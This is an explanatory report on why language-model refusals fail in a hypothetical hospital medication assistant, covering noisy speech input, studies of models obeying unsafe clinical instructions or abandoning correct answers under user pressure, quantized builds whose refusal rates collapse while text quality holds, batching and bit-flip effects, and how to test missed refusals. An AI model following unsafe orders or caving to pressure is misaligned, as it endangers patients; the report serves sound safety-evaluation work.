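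The researchers then tried more descriptions of suicidal thoughts. Only 4 of 14 triggered the banner, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did, so nobody could learn from experience when to expect it.

Reassurance from friends or relatives had a milder effect. When two levels of urgency were both defensible, the advice shifted in 13.3% of replies with such reassurance and 3.3% without it. Only about half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and the doctors considered most of the shifted advice acceptable.

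The test became known for a different finding, that in 33 of 64 replies to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But the 64 replies covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors came from one of them, a severe asthma attack. The service made no such error in another 128 replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. The 52% figure therefore describes two conditions that get worse over time, and it would be a mistake to apply it to emergencies in general.

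Crisis responses were also often incomplete in *Large language models for late-life depression*, which compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 replies, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4. An incomplete response could still contain some of the right help, so these counts don't measure how often the advice was dangerous. A noise test needs noise-free requests for comparison, because some failures will occur without any noise.

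Other studies of extra text measured what models recommended or repeated, not whether they refused. Singh's *Your AI Health Advice May Be Influenced by Drug Ads, Study Finds* describes a Mount Sinai test of 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases. The models chose an advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% when a clearly labelled one came before the case. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for plainly inferior drugs. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that nine models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes.

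The hospital's assistant might face the same problem if it retrieves documents before it answers. An old ward protocol that wrongly permits crushing a tablet would then compete with whatever the model learned about refusing.

### Pressure and the Mount Sinai study

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested how often 20 models would follow a person's instruction when it conflicted with patient safety. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2026, and Communications Medicine published the reviewed version in September, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*.

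The researchers used 501 variants of 50 invented scenarios, plus 100 cases adapted from discharge recommendations in MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. In one of the adapted cases, the chart calls for blood tests within a week of discharge, and the new instruction is to save work by arranging neither tests nor a follow-up visit. The model then picks one of four actions. Options A and B are unsafe, and C and D are safe actions such as confirming an allergy or escalating the decision to someone else.

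Each case appeared with neutral wording and with six kinds of pressure: an order from a superior, an assurance that someone else was responsible, urgency, a threat, a claim that colleagues had already complied, and impersonal wording that presented the task as a routine process. Some prompts also contained a brief reminder to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. Ten runs of every combination produced just over 10 million responses.

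| Cases | Harmful choices without reminder | Harmful choices with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All 601 | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| 501 invented variants | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 adapted discharge cases | 46.6% | 24.5% |

Market Business News reports that the reminder reduced harmful choices in 19 of the 20 models. This is a large effect for one sentence, but about three-fifths of the harmful choices remained.

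Pressure made less difference than the reminder. Without a reminder, the models chose a harmful action in 14.3% of responses under neutral wording and 16.0% under a superior's order. These figures should be treated with caution, because the preprint's overall average of 16.6% is higher than its figure for any single condition. Still, the models chose harmful actions nearly as often without added pressure as with it. Omar and colleagues interpret the results as obedience to authority, but a general readiness to follow instructions explains more of them.

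The gap between the two kinds of case matters more for the hospital. Omar and colleagues suggest it arises because real medical text is ambiguous and makes an unsafe instruction look routine. Some of the adapted instructions may also have been less clearly wrong, since doctors sometimes cancel a follow-up visit for good reasons. Either way, the models did much worse on the less obvious cases, and the nurse's morphine question resembles those.

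Responses also varied between identical runs. According to Market Business News, all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of the groups of ten runs. Some of the other groups switched between safe and harmful answers. Market Business News calls the models open-weight, but the preprint also mentions proprietary and medically tuned models, and lists them only in a supplement. The preprint's rates can't be used as estimates for any particular current model.

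*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes a test with medical images in which users pressed models to accept a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Users were most persuasive when they claimed to be a senior physician. The test measured accuracy rather than refusals, and the models are now old.

Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* examines a failure closer to a missed refusal. Researchers first confirmed that three GPT and two Llama models could match brand-name drugs to their generic names, such as Tylenol to acetaminophen. They then told the models that Tylenol had new side effects and asked them to write a note advising people to take acetaminophen instead. The two are the same drug, so a model that used what it knew would decline.

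### What a multiple-choice test can show

Lettered answers can be scored without an LLM judge, whose mistakes could affect the result, and the options stay the same when the researchers add pressure or a reminder. The Mount Sinai study is therefore good evidence that a reminder reduces harmful choices in these cases. It is much weaker evidence of how often an assistant would do harm on a ward, and according to Market Business News, the published paper explicitly makes no such estimate.

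The scores are hard to interpret partly because two of the four options are harmful, so a model that picked letters at random would score 50%, close to the 46.6% for the discharge cases. The models were not picking at random, since they chose option A about nine times as often as option B. But the preprint assigns the unsafe actions to A and B, and its main text doesn't mention shuffling the options. If they weren't shuffled, a model that tends to choose the first letter would look more harmful than it is.

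The format also offers the model a safe option, "escalate for guidance". On a ward, the assistant would have to come up with that option on its own, so it could perform worse there. In other respects the format is harsher than real use, because the model can't ask a question or comply in part and add a warning.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a similar objection to the ChatGPT Health test, which also forced the service to choose a letter and banned clarifying questions. In open models, internal features that respond to medical content were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter. Answering with a letter also skips the opening words that ordinary refusals seem to depend on. For both reasons, a model could do worse when choosing letters than in conversation, or the reverse.

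Every case in the Mount Sinai study contained an unsafe instruction. A model that escalated everything would get a perfect score, so the study can't measure how many legitimate requests the reminder would delay.

### A noise test for the hospital

The hospital can avoid most of these limits by testing free-text replies to its own kind of request. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the study behind the earlier figures from Kenyan clinics, shows that evaluation on real encounters is practical. The hospital should also grade the severity of the failures it finds, as the study's evaluators did when they judged 37 of the 115 potentially harmful responses to be major safety concerns and 78 to be minor.

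Staff would first record real inputs for two weeks, with approval and protection for patients' details. At 2,000 requests a day, this gives 28,000 requests, of which about 280 should be declined if the assumed 1% is right. Someone listens to a sample of the recordings, writes down what each nurse said and compares it with the recogniser's text to find the rates of lost qualifiers, wrong numbers, swapped drug names and words from another conversation. Staff make a similar list for typing errors and abbreviations, and note how long the conversation was when each request arrived.

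The next step is to reproduce those errors in a fixed set of test requests. For speech, nurses with different accents can read the requests aloud, using the same microphones and recogniser, while recorded ward sounds play at their usual volume. For typing, a program can insert errors at the measured rates. For long conversations, staff can place each request after a real conversation of typical length. Staff should measure urgent requests separately, because people in a hurry speak and type less carefully, and an average error rate would understate errors at the most dangerous moments.

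Each noisy request needs a clean twin, and both go to the assistant in the same configuration. Suppose the hospital tests 400 pairs that it should decline, with these invented results:

| | Noisy version refused | Noisy version answered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version refused | 360 | 22 |
| Clean version answered | 6 | 12 |

The assistant failed to refuse 18 of the clean versions (4.5%) and 34 of the noisy ones (8.5%). Over 7,300 demands a year, noise would add about 290 dangerous answers if real demands were as noisy as those in the test.

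Random sampling would have caused some of the 28 flips anyway. Random flips should go in both directions about equally often, so the difference between the two directions, 22 − 6 = 16, is a better estimate of the noise's effect. Running the clean versions twice would show how many flips to expect without noise.

A pharmacist should then read the 22 requests that the assistant answered only in their noisy versions, without seeing the clean ones. If 15 of them no longer contain any sign of danger, the model failed on the other seven. A better model wouldn't have helped with the 15, so the hospital should improve the microphones or have the assistant read the request back to the nurse.

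The test also needs pairs of legitimate requests, such as the medic's question about adrenaline, because a misheard word can make a routine question sound alarming. Running both sets with and without a safety reminder would show the hospital how many needless refusals and hand-overs the reminder adds for each dangerous answer it prevents, which the Mount Sinai study could not show.

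## Hardware and serving conditions: compression, batching, numerical noise and bit flips

Even when a nurse's request reaches the model as intended, the reply can differ from the one the developer saw in testing because the hospital's computer does the arithmetic differently. The hospital may store the weights in fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Its server may process several nurses' questions at once, and a stray particle may change a number in memory. Staff couldn't detect any of this from the request, so they have to test with the same files, on the same machine and under the same load as on the ward.

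Compression has by far the largest measured effect on refusals. Batching has a small effect, and nobody seems to have measured what bit flips do to refusals.

### Rounding a model to 4 bits

Developers usually publish a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes up 16 gigabytes, which is more than many graphics cards hold. *Quantization* reduces the memory needed by storing the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up a little over 4 gigabytes. A *build* is a copy of a model in a particular numerical format. Anyone can make a 4-bit build, often with a single command, so a hospital may well download one that a stranger made.

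Four bits can represent only 16 values. A common method divides the weights into small groups of, for example, 64 and places 16 evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest weight in each group. It then rounds each weight to the nearest level.

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. With 4 bits, the 16 levels are 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10, a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.15 and a weight of −0.07 becomes −0.05. With 8 bits, the 256 levels would be about 0.003 apart, and rounding would change each weight by at most 0.0015.

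The model multiplies these weights by activations and adds up the products. Here is what the rounding does to two invented requests that produce different activations:

| Activations | Sum with original weights | Sum with rounded weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 3 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2, −1, −3 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.12 |

The three rounding errors cancel for the first request and add up for the second. A real model computes billions of such products for every token. Whether the errors make a refusal or an answer more likely depends on which way rounding moved each weight and on the content of the request.

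AWQ and GPTQ round more cleverly, using sample text to choose values that keep the model's output close to the original. GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on ordinary computers, comes in sizes with names like Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit roughly indicates the bits per weight.

### Builds that write well and refuse less

People who compress a model usually check that it still writes well but assume that it still refuses as it did before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests that assumption on 51 model-format pairs, six of them baselines. The six models are Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2, all open and no larger than about 7 billion parameters.

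For each pair, the audit scored the quality of ordinary replies using several metrics, including BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text. The audit also recorded how often the build refused harmful requests from AdvBench, one of the collections that Larsen used.

Nine builds kept their text quality within 2 points of the baseline, or improved on it, while their refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points:

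| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
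| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A hospital that looked only at the third column would probably approve all nine. The loss of refusals is easier to catch in the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, because their text quality collapsed too.

Kadadekar also checked whether text quality could predict safety and found that it couldn't. For each of 36 combinations of a quality score and a safety score, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

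The list of nine includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds but no GGUF build at Q4_K_M or above. However, one of the six Q4_K_M builds failed the audit's wider safety checks.

The size of the drops depends on how one counts refusals. The audit also used an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's replies). By the judge's labels, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ, 51 for GPTQ and 8 for Q3_K_S, so the Q3_K_S build in the table would fall below the audit's 10-point threshold. On one Mistral build, the judge and a simple search for refusal phrases differed by 65 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them and did not remove any build from the list. The drops of 50 points or more seem too large to be counting errors, but the drops of 12 or 14 points are less certain.

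The dangerous builds also tended to lose their standard refusal openings and start refusals in more varied ways. This fits the earlier account, in which a refusal depends heavily on its first few words. Kadadekar turned four such changes into a screening score. It flagged all nine dangerous builds and one borderline build, and it rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. But the weights and cut-offs came from the same 45 builds, so the score would need recalibrating before use elsewhere.

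Examining the models' internals was less useful for telling safe builds from dangerous ones. The direction that controls refusal was almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build as in the original model, even where refusals had collapsed. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of both safe and dangerous builds.

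### A 4-bit build that refused more

Compression reduced refusals in this audit, but Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found a build that refused more after compression.

The study compared 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 16-bit originals. Kaya pre-registered the tests and decision rules before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry. Each build received the same 400 harmful requests, worded to get past a model's refusals, at temperature zero. The original Llama model fulfilled 45.0% of them and the 4-bit build 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The 4-bit build declined 54 requests that the original fulfilled and fulfilled 13 that the original declined.

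The 8-bit build of the same model showed no clear change. The 4-bit build also did better, by 7.2 points, under a second judge with a slightly different criterion, whether a reply was unsafe.

Compression probably didn't make the model safer in any useful sense. Kaya also sent 210 harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones, and the 4-bit build refused 15.2% of them, compared with 9.5% for the original. The two builds refused plainly worded harmless requests about equally often. The 4-bit build seems to have become more likely to refuse a certain style of writing, but no better at recognising harm. The comparison of harmless requests wasn't part of the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

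The two Qwen models showed no significant change on the 400 requests. In an earlier run on 200 other requests, 4-bit Qwen3-4B had appeared to comply 10 percentage points more often than its original, but the difference on the 400 was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A separate stress test measured whether models return to refusing after a reply has started badly. In that test, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original. The same kind of compression therefore made one model refuse more and another comply more.

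### Tracing the change to the rounding error

Llama-3.2-3B may have shifted because any disturbance of that size would make it refuse more, or because the particular pattern of rounding errors matters, as it did in the example with three weights.

Kaya separated these explanations by building models with fake rounding errors. In one version, every error had its sign reversed, so that a weight of 0.12 that rounding had lowered to 0.10 went up to 0.14 instead. Other versions shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size, or kept the real pattern and halved or doubled it. These are the changes in how often Llama-3.2-3B complied with the 400 requests:

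| Change to the weights | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | −10.3 |
| Real errors, half size | −5.8 |
| Real errors, double size | −17.8 |
| Real errors, signs reversed | +3.7 |
| Errors shuffled within groups (three versions) | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors of the same size (three versions) | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The effect grows steadily with the size of the real errors and appears to change direction when the errors do. The six shuffled and random versions average −1.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that the specific rounding error accounts for most of the shift.

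The result is somewhat less clear than the average suggests. The three shuffled versions average −4.8 points, nearly half the real effect, and the sign-reversed version on its own can't be distinguished from no change. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the shift may not depend on the direction of the errors. Six random versions are also a small sample, given how widely their results vary.

Quality checks can miss changes in how often a model complies. Kaya measured quality by the probability that a build assigns to the original model's harmless replies. The half-size errors hardly changed this probability, but the model complied 5.8 points less often. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B lost less on this measure than either Qwen model, yet it had the largest shift on the 400 requests.

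### Why the two studies can both be right

The two studies overlap most closely on Llama 3.2 3B, where their results appear to contradict each other. In Kadadekar's audit, the model's GPTQ build refused 20.9 points less often than the original. In Kaya's study, a GPTQ build of the same model complied 5.2 points less often than the original.

But the result of GPTQ depends on the software and on the sample text used to choose the rounded values, so two GPTQ builds of one model can contain quite different errors. If the pattern of errors determines the direction of the change, as Kaya found, the two builds can change in opposite directions and both measurements can be correct.

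The requests also differed. AdvBench contains plainly worded harmful requests, and a model that refuses nearly all of them has little room to refuse more. The original Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45% of Kaya's requests, so its compliance could rise or fall substantially. This difference probably explains some of the contrast, though nobody has run both sets of requests on both sets of builds, or tried sign-reversed errors on the builds that did worst in Kadadekar's audit.

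The two studies mostly agree. Both found that 8-bit builds kept close to the original's refusal rate, and neither found a large shift with Q4_K_M. In Kadadekar's audit, Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points by the judge's labels, and it had no significant effect on the two models Kaya tested it on. Both studies also found that a build can pass a text-quality check even when its refusals have changed.

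If the imaginary hospital replaced its original model with a build that refused 12 percentage points less often, the smallest drop in Kadadekar's list, its 7,300 demands a year would yield about 876 more dangerous answers. That estimate is worrying but rough. AdvBench requests differ from medication questions, so the real figure could be far lower or higher, but no other effect in this part of the evidence comes near that size. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing any 4-bit build with its original. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits instead of 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which seems a small increase for a hospital.

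The comparison has to use rates, not single replies. In the stress test, even the 8-bit builds worded most replies differently from the originals, and the judge's label changed for 3 to 10% of requests. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the overall rate barely changed. A list of requests whose labels changed is therefore poor evidence that a build is worse. However, a nurse whose request changed from a refusal to a dangerous answer is still at risk, even if another nurse's request is newly refused.

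Neither study supports reliable conclusions about larger models. Kadadekar warns against applying the audit to models with 13 or 70 billion parameters or to the leading commercial ones.

### Requests that share a processor

Graphics processors work most efficiently on many requests at a time, so serving software groups requests into a *batch*. A nurse's question may run alone at four in the morning and with seven others at ten. The software doesn't mix the texts, and in exact arithmetic the other questions would not affect the answer she gets.

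Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces and adds the pieces in parallel. The fastest way to split them depends on the batch size, so the nurse's numbers may be added in a different order at ten o'clock than at four. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but they can change which first word scores highest, just as rounding differences caused some of Larsen's flips at temperature zero.

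Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching changes a refusal. The first experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batches of up to 32 requests. Under automatic scoring, the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, while scores on questions of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness changed in 0.14%.

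That looked as if batching affected safety in particular. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Many of the rest were refusals that the model had reworded and the scoring program had misread. This correction lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. That figure is rough because a single reviewer made the judgements, but it is likely to be closer to the truth than 0.51%.

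A second experiment extended the test to 15 models, and the share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0.00% to 2.39%. These numbers come only from automatic scoring, so many of the flips may again be false alarms. Across the models, safety labels were no more likely to change than other labels. Flips from answering to refusing (159) outnumbered flips from refusing to answering (81).

The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile. How often a model's text changed at all when the batch size changed was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.909. A hospital could check this easily, without collecting any dangerous requests.

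Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. The experiment found no overall effect, but it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 points, and the server's records confirmed in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 went towards the unsafe side. This justifies continued monitoring but little more, because the sample is small and the larger experiment tended in the opposite direction.

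The last experiment tested whether the order in which numbers are added causes the flips. A *kernel* is a small program that performs one kind of calculation on the graphics processor, and a batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had looked like flips in the first experiment, using one type of server. With the standard kernels, 22 of them flipped. With the batch-invariant kernels, none flipped and the text didn't change in any case. For this type of server and these three small models, the order of the sums seems to be the whole cause.

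At a rate of 0.16%, batching would flip the response to about 12 of the hospital's 7,300 demands a year, some of them towards refusal. A badly chosen build could flip many more, and Kadadekar recommends checking quantization first.

Like greedy decoding, batch-invariant kernels make replies more consistent but not more correct. They help the hospital with testing. Without them, replies can change with server load, so a test that staff run on a quiet Sunday is only approximate evidence of how the model will reply on a busy Monday morning.

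### Random noise inside the model

Compression and batching both introduce small errors throughout the calculation. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random numbers to the activations to see more generally how much disturbance a refusal can withstand.

At each layer *l* of the model they replaced the activations *A* with

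A′ₗ = Aₗ + εₗ, where εₗ ~ N(0, σ²).

Here ε is *Gaussian noise*, a new random number for every activation, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and σ sets the typical size of the noise. The noise pushes the activations in no particular direction, so any effect on refusals is untargeted.

Shahani and Scheutz tested open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, mostly from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on harmful instructions that such models normally refuse. In most of the models, noise increased the share of harmful replies by up to 27%, which probably means percentage points, since a relative increase of 27% on a very low starting rate would hardly be visible. Larger models weren't consistently more robust. Gemma 7B was less robust to the noise than Gemma 2B, while Gemma-2 27B was more robust than either.

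Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. As the noise grew, it went from coherent refusals to gibberish or silence without first writing harmful replies. Shahani and Scheutz suspect this is because its reinforcement learning explicitly rewarded harmlessness. But this is only a guess, since Qwen2.5 also had a different design from the weaker Qwen2 and was trained on more than twice as much text. Its resistance to noise also doesn't carry over to compression. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rate of the same model's 2-bit build fell by 12 points.

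The paper also concludes that deeper safety training gives no extra protection against noise. But the supporting experiment trained Gemma 2B on school mathematics and measured mathematics scores, so it is weak evidence about safety training.

How much the hospital should worry about this kind of noise depends on whether real hardware ever produces it, and the experiment wasn't designed to answer that. For each model, Shahani and Scheutz tried noise of different sizes, then concentrated on the range in which the score changed significantly and the text was still readable. This is a sensible way to show that such a range exists, but it can't show how often a machine's noise would fall within it, because they chose the noise for its effect.

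The comparison with known hardware errors isn't encouraging for the analogy:

- Rounding from quantization affects nearly every weight, as the noise affects every activation, but it is fixed. The same build has the same errors every time, and they can push steadily in one direction.
- Rounding from batching varies from run to run and touches every layer, so it is the closest match in kind. It is probably far smaller, since the noise had to be large enough to change the results visibly.
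- A bit flip changes one number, sometimes by an enormous amount, and leaves the others alone until the error spreads.

Analogue chips, which compute with voltages or currents instead of digits, produce roughly Gaussian noise, but hospitals don't run language models on them. Kaya's random versions of Llama-3.2-3B are a more realistic test in one respect, because their noise was exactly as large as the error of a real 4-bit build, though it was in the weights rather than the activations. It raised compliance by 6.5 points in one version and by less than a point in the other two, so noise of a realistic size can weaken refusals but doesn't reliably do so.

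Even without noise, Mistral 7B gave harmful replies to about 70% of the study's instructions. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1 did so for 71%, compared with about 1% for the ordinary Llama model. A hospital that picks a retrained version because it reasons better could lose most of the original model's refusals before any hardware error occurs.

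### Bit flips

A *bit flip* is an accidental change of a bit from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. It can happen when a high-energy particle strikes a memory cell or when voltage or temperature fluctuates. Flips are more likely in ageing components and in chips run at lower voltage to save energy. Engineers call these flips *soft errors*. They do no permanent damage and may vanish when the computer repeats the calculation, which makes them hard to trace.

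What a flip does depends on which bit it hits. A computer commonly stores a number as 32 bits that encode a sign, an exponent *e* and a fraction *m*:

value = ± (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127).

Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the value by at most about one part in eight million. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 128 to *e*, which multiplies the value by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a flip of this bit turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37 in the middle of a calculation.

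Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the instructions of a graphics processor while it ran six small models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3.2 3B. On average, one flip led to an abnormal result in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Abnormal results include crashes and any output that differed from the fault-free one by even one token, so harmless changes of wording count.

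With more flips, crashes became the main failure. A crash is usually better for the hospital than a silent error, because the nurse sees that the assistant is down and calls the pharmacist. In a silent error, the model finishes its reply and nothing indicates a fault. For most bits, around 1% of flips or less caused silent errors, but for the highest exponent bit the rate was 23.4% in the GPT-2 models and 24.2% in the Llama models.

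The most fragile component was the last one in the model, which turns the activations into a score for each token. The choice between "I'm" and "To" depends on these scores, so there is some reason to think that a bit flip in this component could turn a refusal into an answer.

These percentages assume a flip has already happened, so they don't measure how often a server fails. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collects typical bit-flip rates for different kinds of hardware. The last column below applies each rate to an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights (128 billion bits), as if all the weights were in that kind of memory.

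| Hardware | Share of bits in error | Wrong bits in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with error correction | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 to 1 |
| On-chip memory at normal voltage | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ | 13 to 1,300 |
| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,300 to 13,000 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 130,000 to 1.3 million |

A hospital server with error-correcting memory belongs in the first row, while a satellite or a robot working inside a damaged reactor would belong nearer the last.

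Wen and colleagues flipped bits in the weights of models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters and sorted the corrupted replies into four types: malformed text, drift from one language into another, faulty reasoning in correct sentences, and replies that stopped too early. At low error rates, faulty reasoning was the most common type. On mathematics problems, the other types appeared as the error rate rose, and malformed text eventually became the most common. On programming tasks the change was abrupt, and all of the corrupted replies were malformed above an error rate of 10⁻⁹.

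The low rates are therefore more dangerous for a nurse, who would ignore gibberish but could act on a fluent reply with a wrong step in it, because it looks like any other reply.

Neither study measured refusals. Chai and colleagues used six ordinary tasks, including sentence completion, news summaries and school mathematics, and Wen and colleagues used competition mathematics and programming. Some of the models would have been unsuitable for measuring them anyway. GPT-2 never had safety training, and Wen and colleagues tested a DeepSeek version of Llama 8B, of the kind that gave harmful replies to 71% of instructions in the noise experiment. It would be straightforward to measure refusals under bit flips with the same tools and a safety-trained model, and the experiment seems worthwhile for anyone who plans to use such a model where radiation is high.

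The faults in the two studies would have very different effects on the ward. A flip during a calculation, as in the tests by Chai and colleagues, would usually spoil only one reply. A flip in a stored weight, as in those by Wen and colleagues, stays until the server reloads the model, and every nurse who asks a question in the meantime uses the damaged copy. The hospital can guard against this with little effort by comparing the weights in memory with the original file every night and reloading them if they differ. A damaged copy could then face at most about a day's worth of requests that it should decline, or some 20.

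## Measuring how often refusals fail

Researchers have measured unreliable refusals on other models and requests, so the hospital's staff have to test their own system to find its failure rate.

To measure how often refusals fail, staff write down which requests the assistant must decline, collect a sample that resembles real use, send it through the complete application, label the replies, and estimate the rates of missed refusals and over-refusals. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from such a test: there must be enough requests, they must resemble those in real use, and the results must hold for wordings that were not tested. A huge test made of hacking requests would meet only the first condition, so the hospital would learn little from it about how the assistant handles questions on crushed tablets.

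### Writing the rules and finding the requests

Testers can tell when ordinary software has failed because it has a specification. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that language models have none. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only with a stated definition of failure. The hospital could define failure through a set of rules, one of which might be that the assistant must never explain how to crush a slow-release medicine. Two pharmacists could apply the draft rules to the same 200 requests and rewrite any rule on which they often disagree. The rules also have to cover the assistant's replies. Crushing instructions with a warning should count as a missed refusal, and handing the request over to the pharmacist should count as a success.

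The sample should match the *operational profile*, meaning the kinds of requests that occur in real use and how often each occurs. Two weeks of the ward's recordings contain only about 280 demands, which staff have to find by judging the requests without looking at the replies. Searching the log for the assistant's refusals would be quicker, but it would invalidate the test because it would miss every request the assistant wrongly answered. Staff can save time by searching for the names of risky medicines, provided they also read a random sample of the remaining requests to see what the search missed.

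Legitimate requests are much easier to find. If the assistant refuses 30 of 2,000, its over-refusal rate is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.1%. At that rate, it would needlessly refuse roughly 10,800 requests a year.

### Testing the complete application

A model's developer usually tests the model alone, but nurses use it with a speech recogniser, a system prompt (the hospital's standing instructions to the model) and a document search. In *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), Singapore's government technology agency recommends testing the whole application as a black box, through the same interface that users have. The agency tested two chatbots this way before their public release and found problems early enough for the developers to fix them.

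For the hospital, a test should run in the ward's own configuration, from the recorded or typed input to what the nurse sees on the screen.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives similar advice in its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It adds that testers should examine the parts separately, because a correct output can hide a fault. For example, the hospital's assistant might decline the morphine question only because its document search returned nothing. Testers could mistake this for a working refusal, but the assistant might answer the question once the search was repaired.

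### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the assistant misses a share *p* of the refusals it should give. The chance that it handles *n* independent demands without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above this bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower.

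| Missed-refusal rate to rule out | Failure-free demands needed | Time the ward takes to produce them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 days |
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 years |

The hospital is unlikely to keep the same configuration for four years, and a substantial change restarts the count. Pharmacists can write extra requests to speed up the count, but then the sample depends on how well they guess what nurses would ask.

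IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for riskier uses. These numbers suit a first check, but 50 clean replies are still compatible with a missed-refusal rate of 5.8%, or about 420 dangerous answers a year at the hospital. Even 200 clean replies are compatible with a rate of 1.5%. According to a footnote in the guidance, roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. This is wrong, because the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is only about 63%, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

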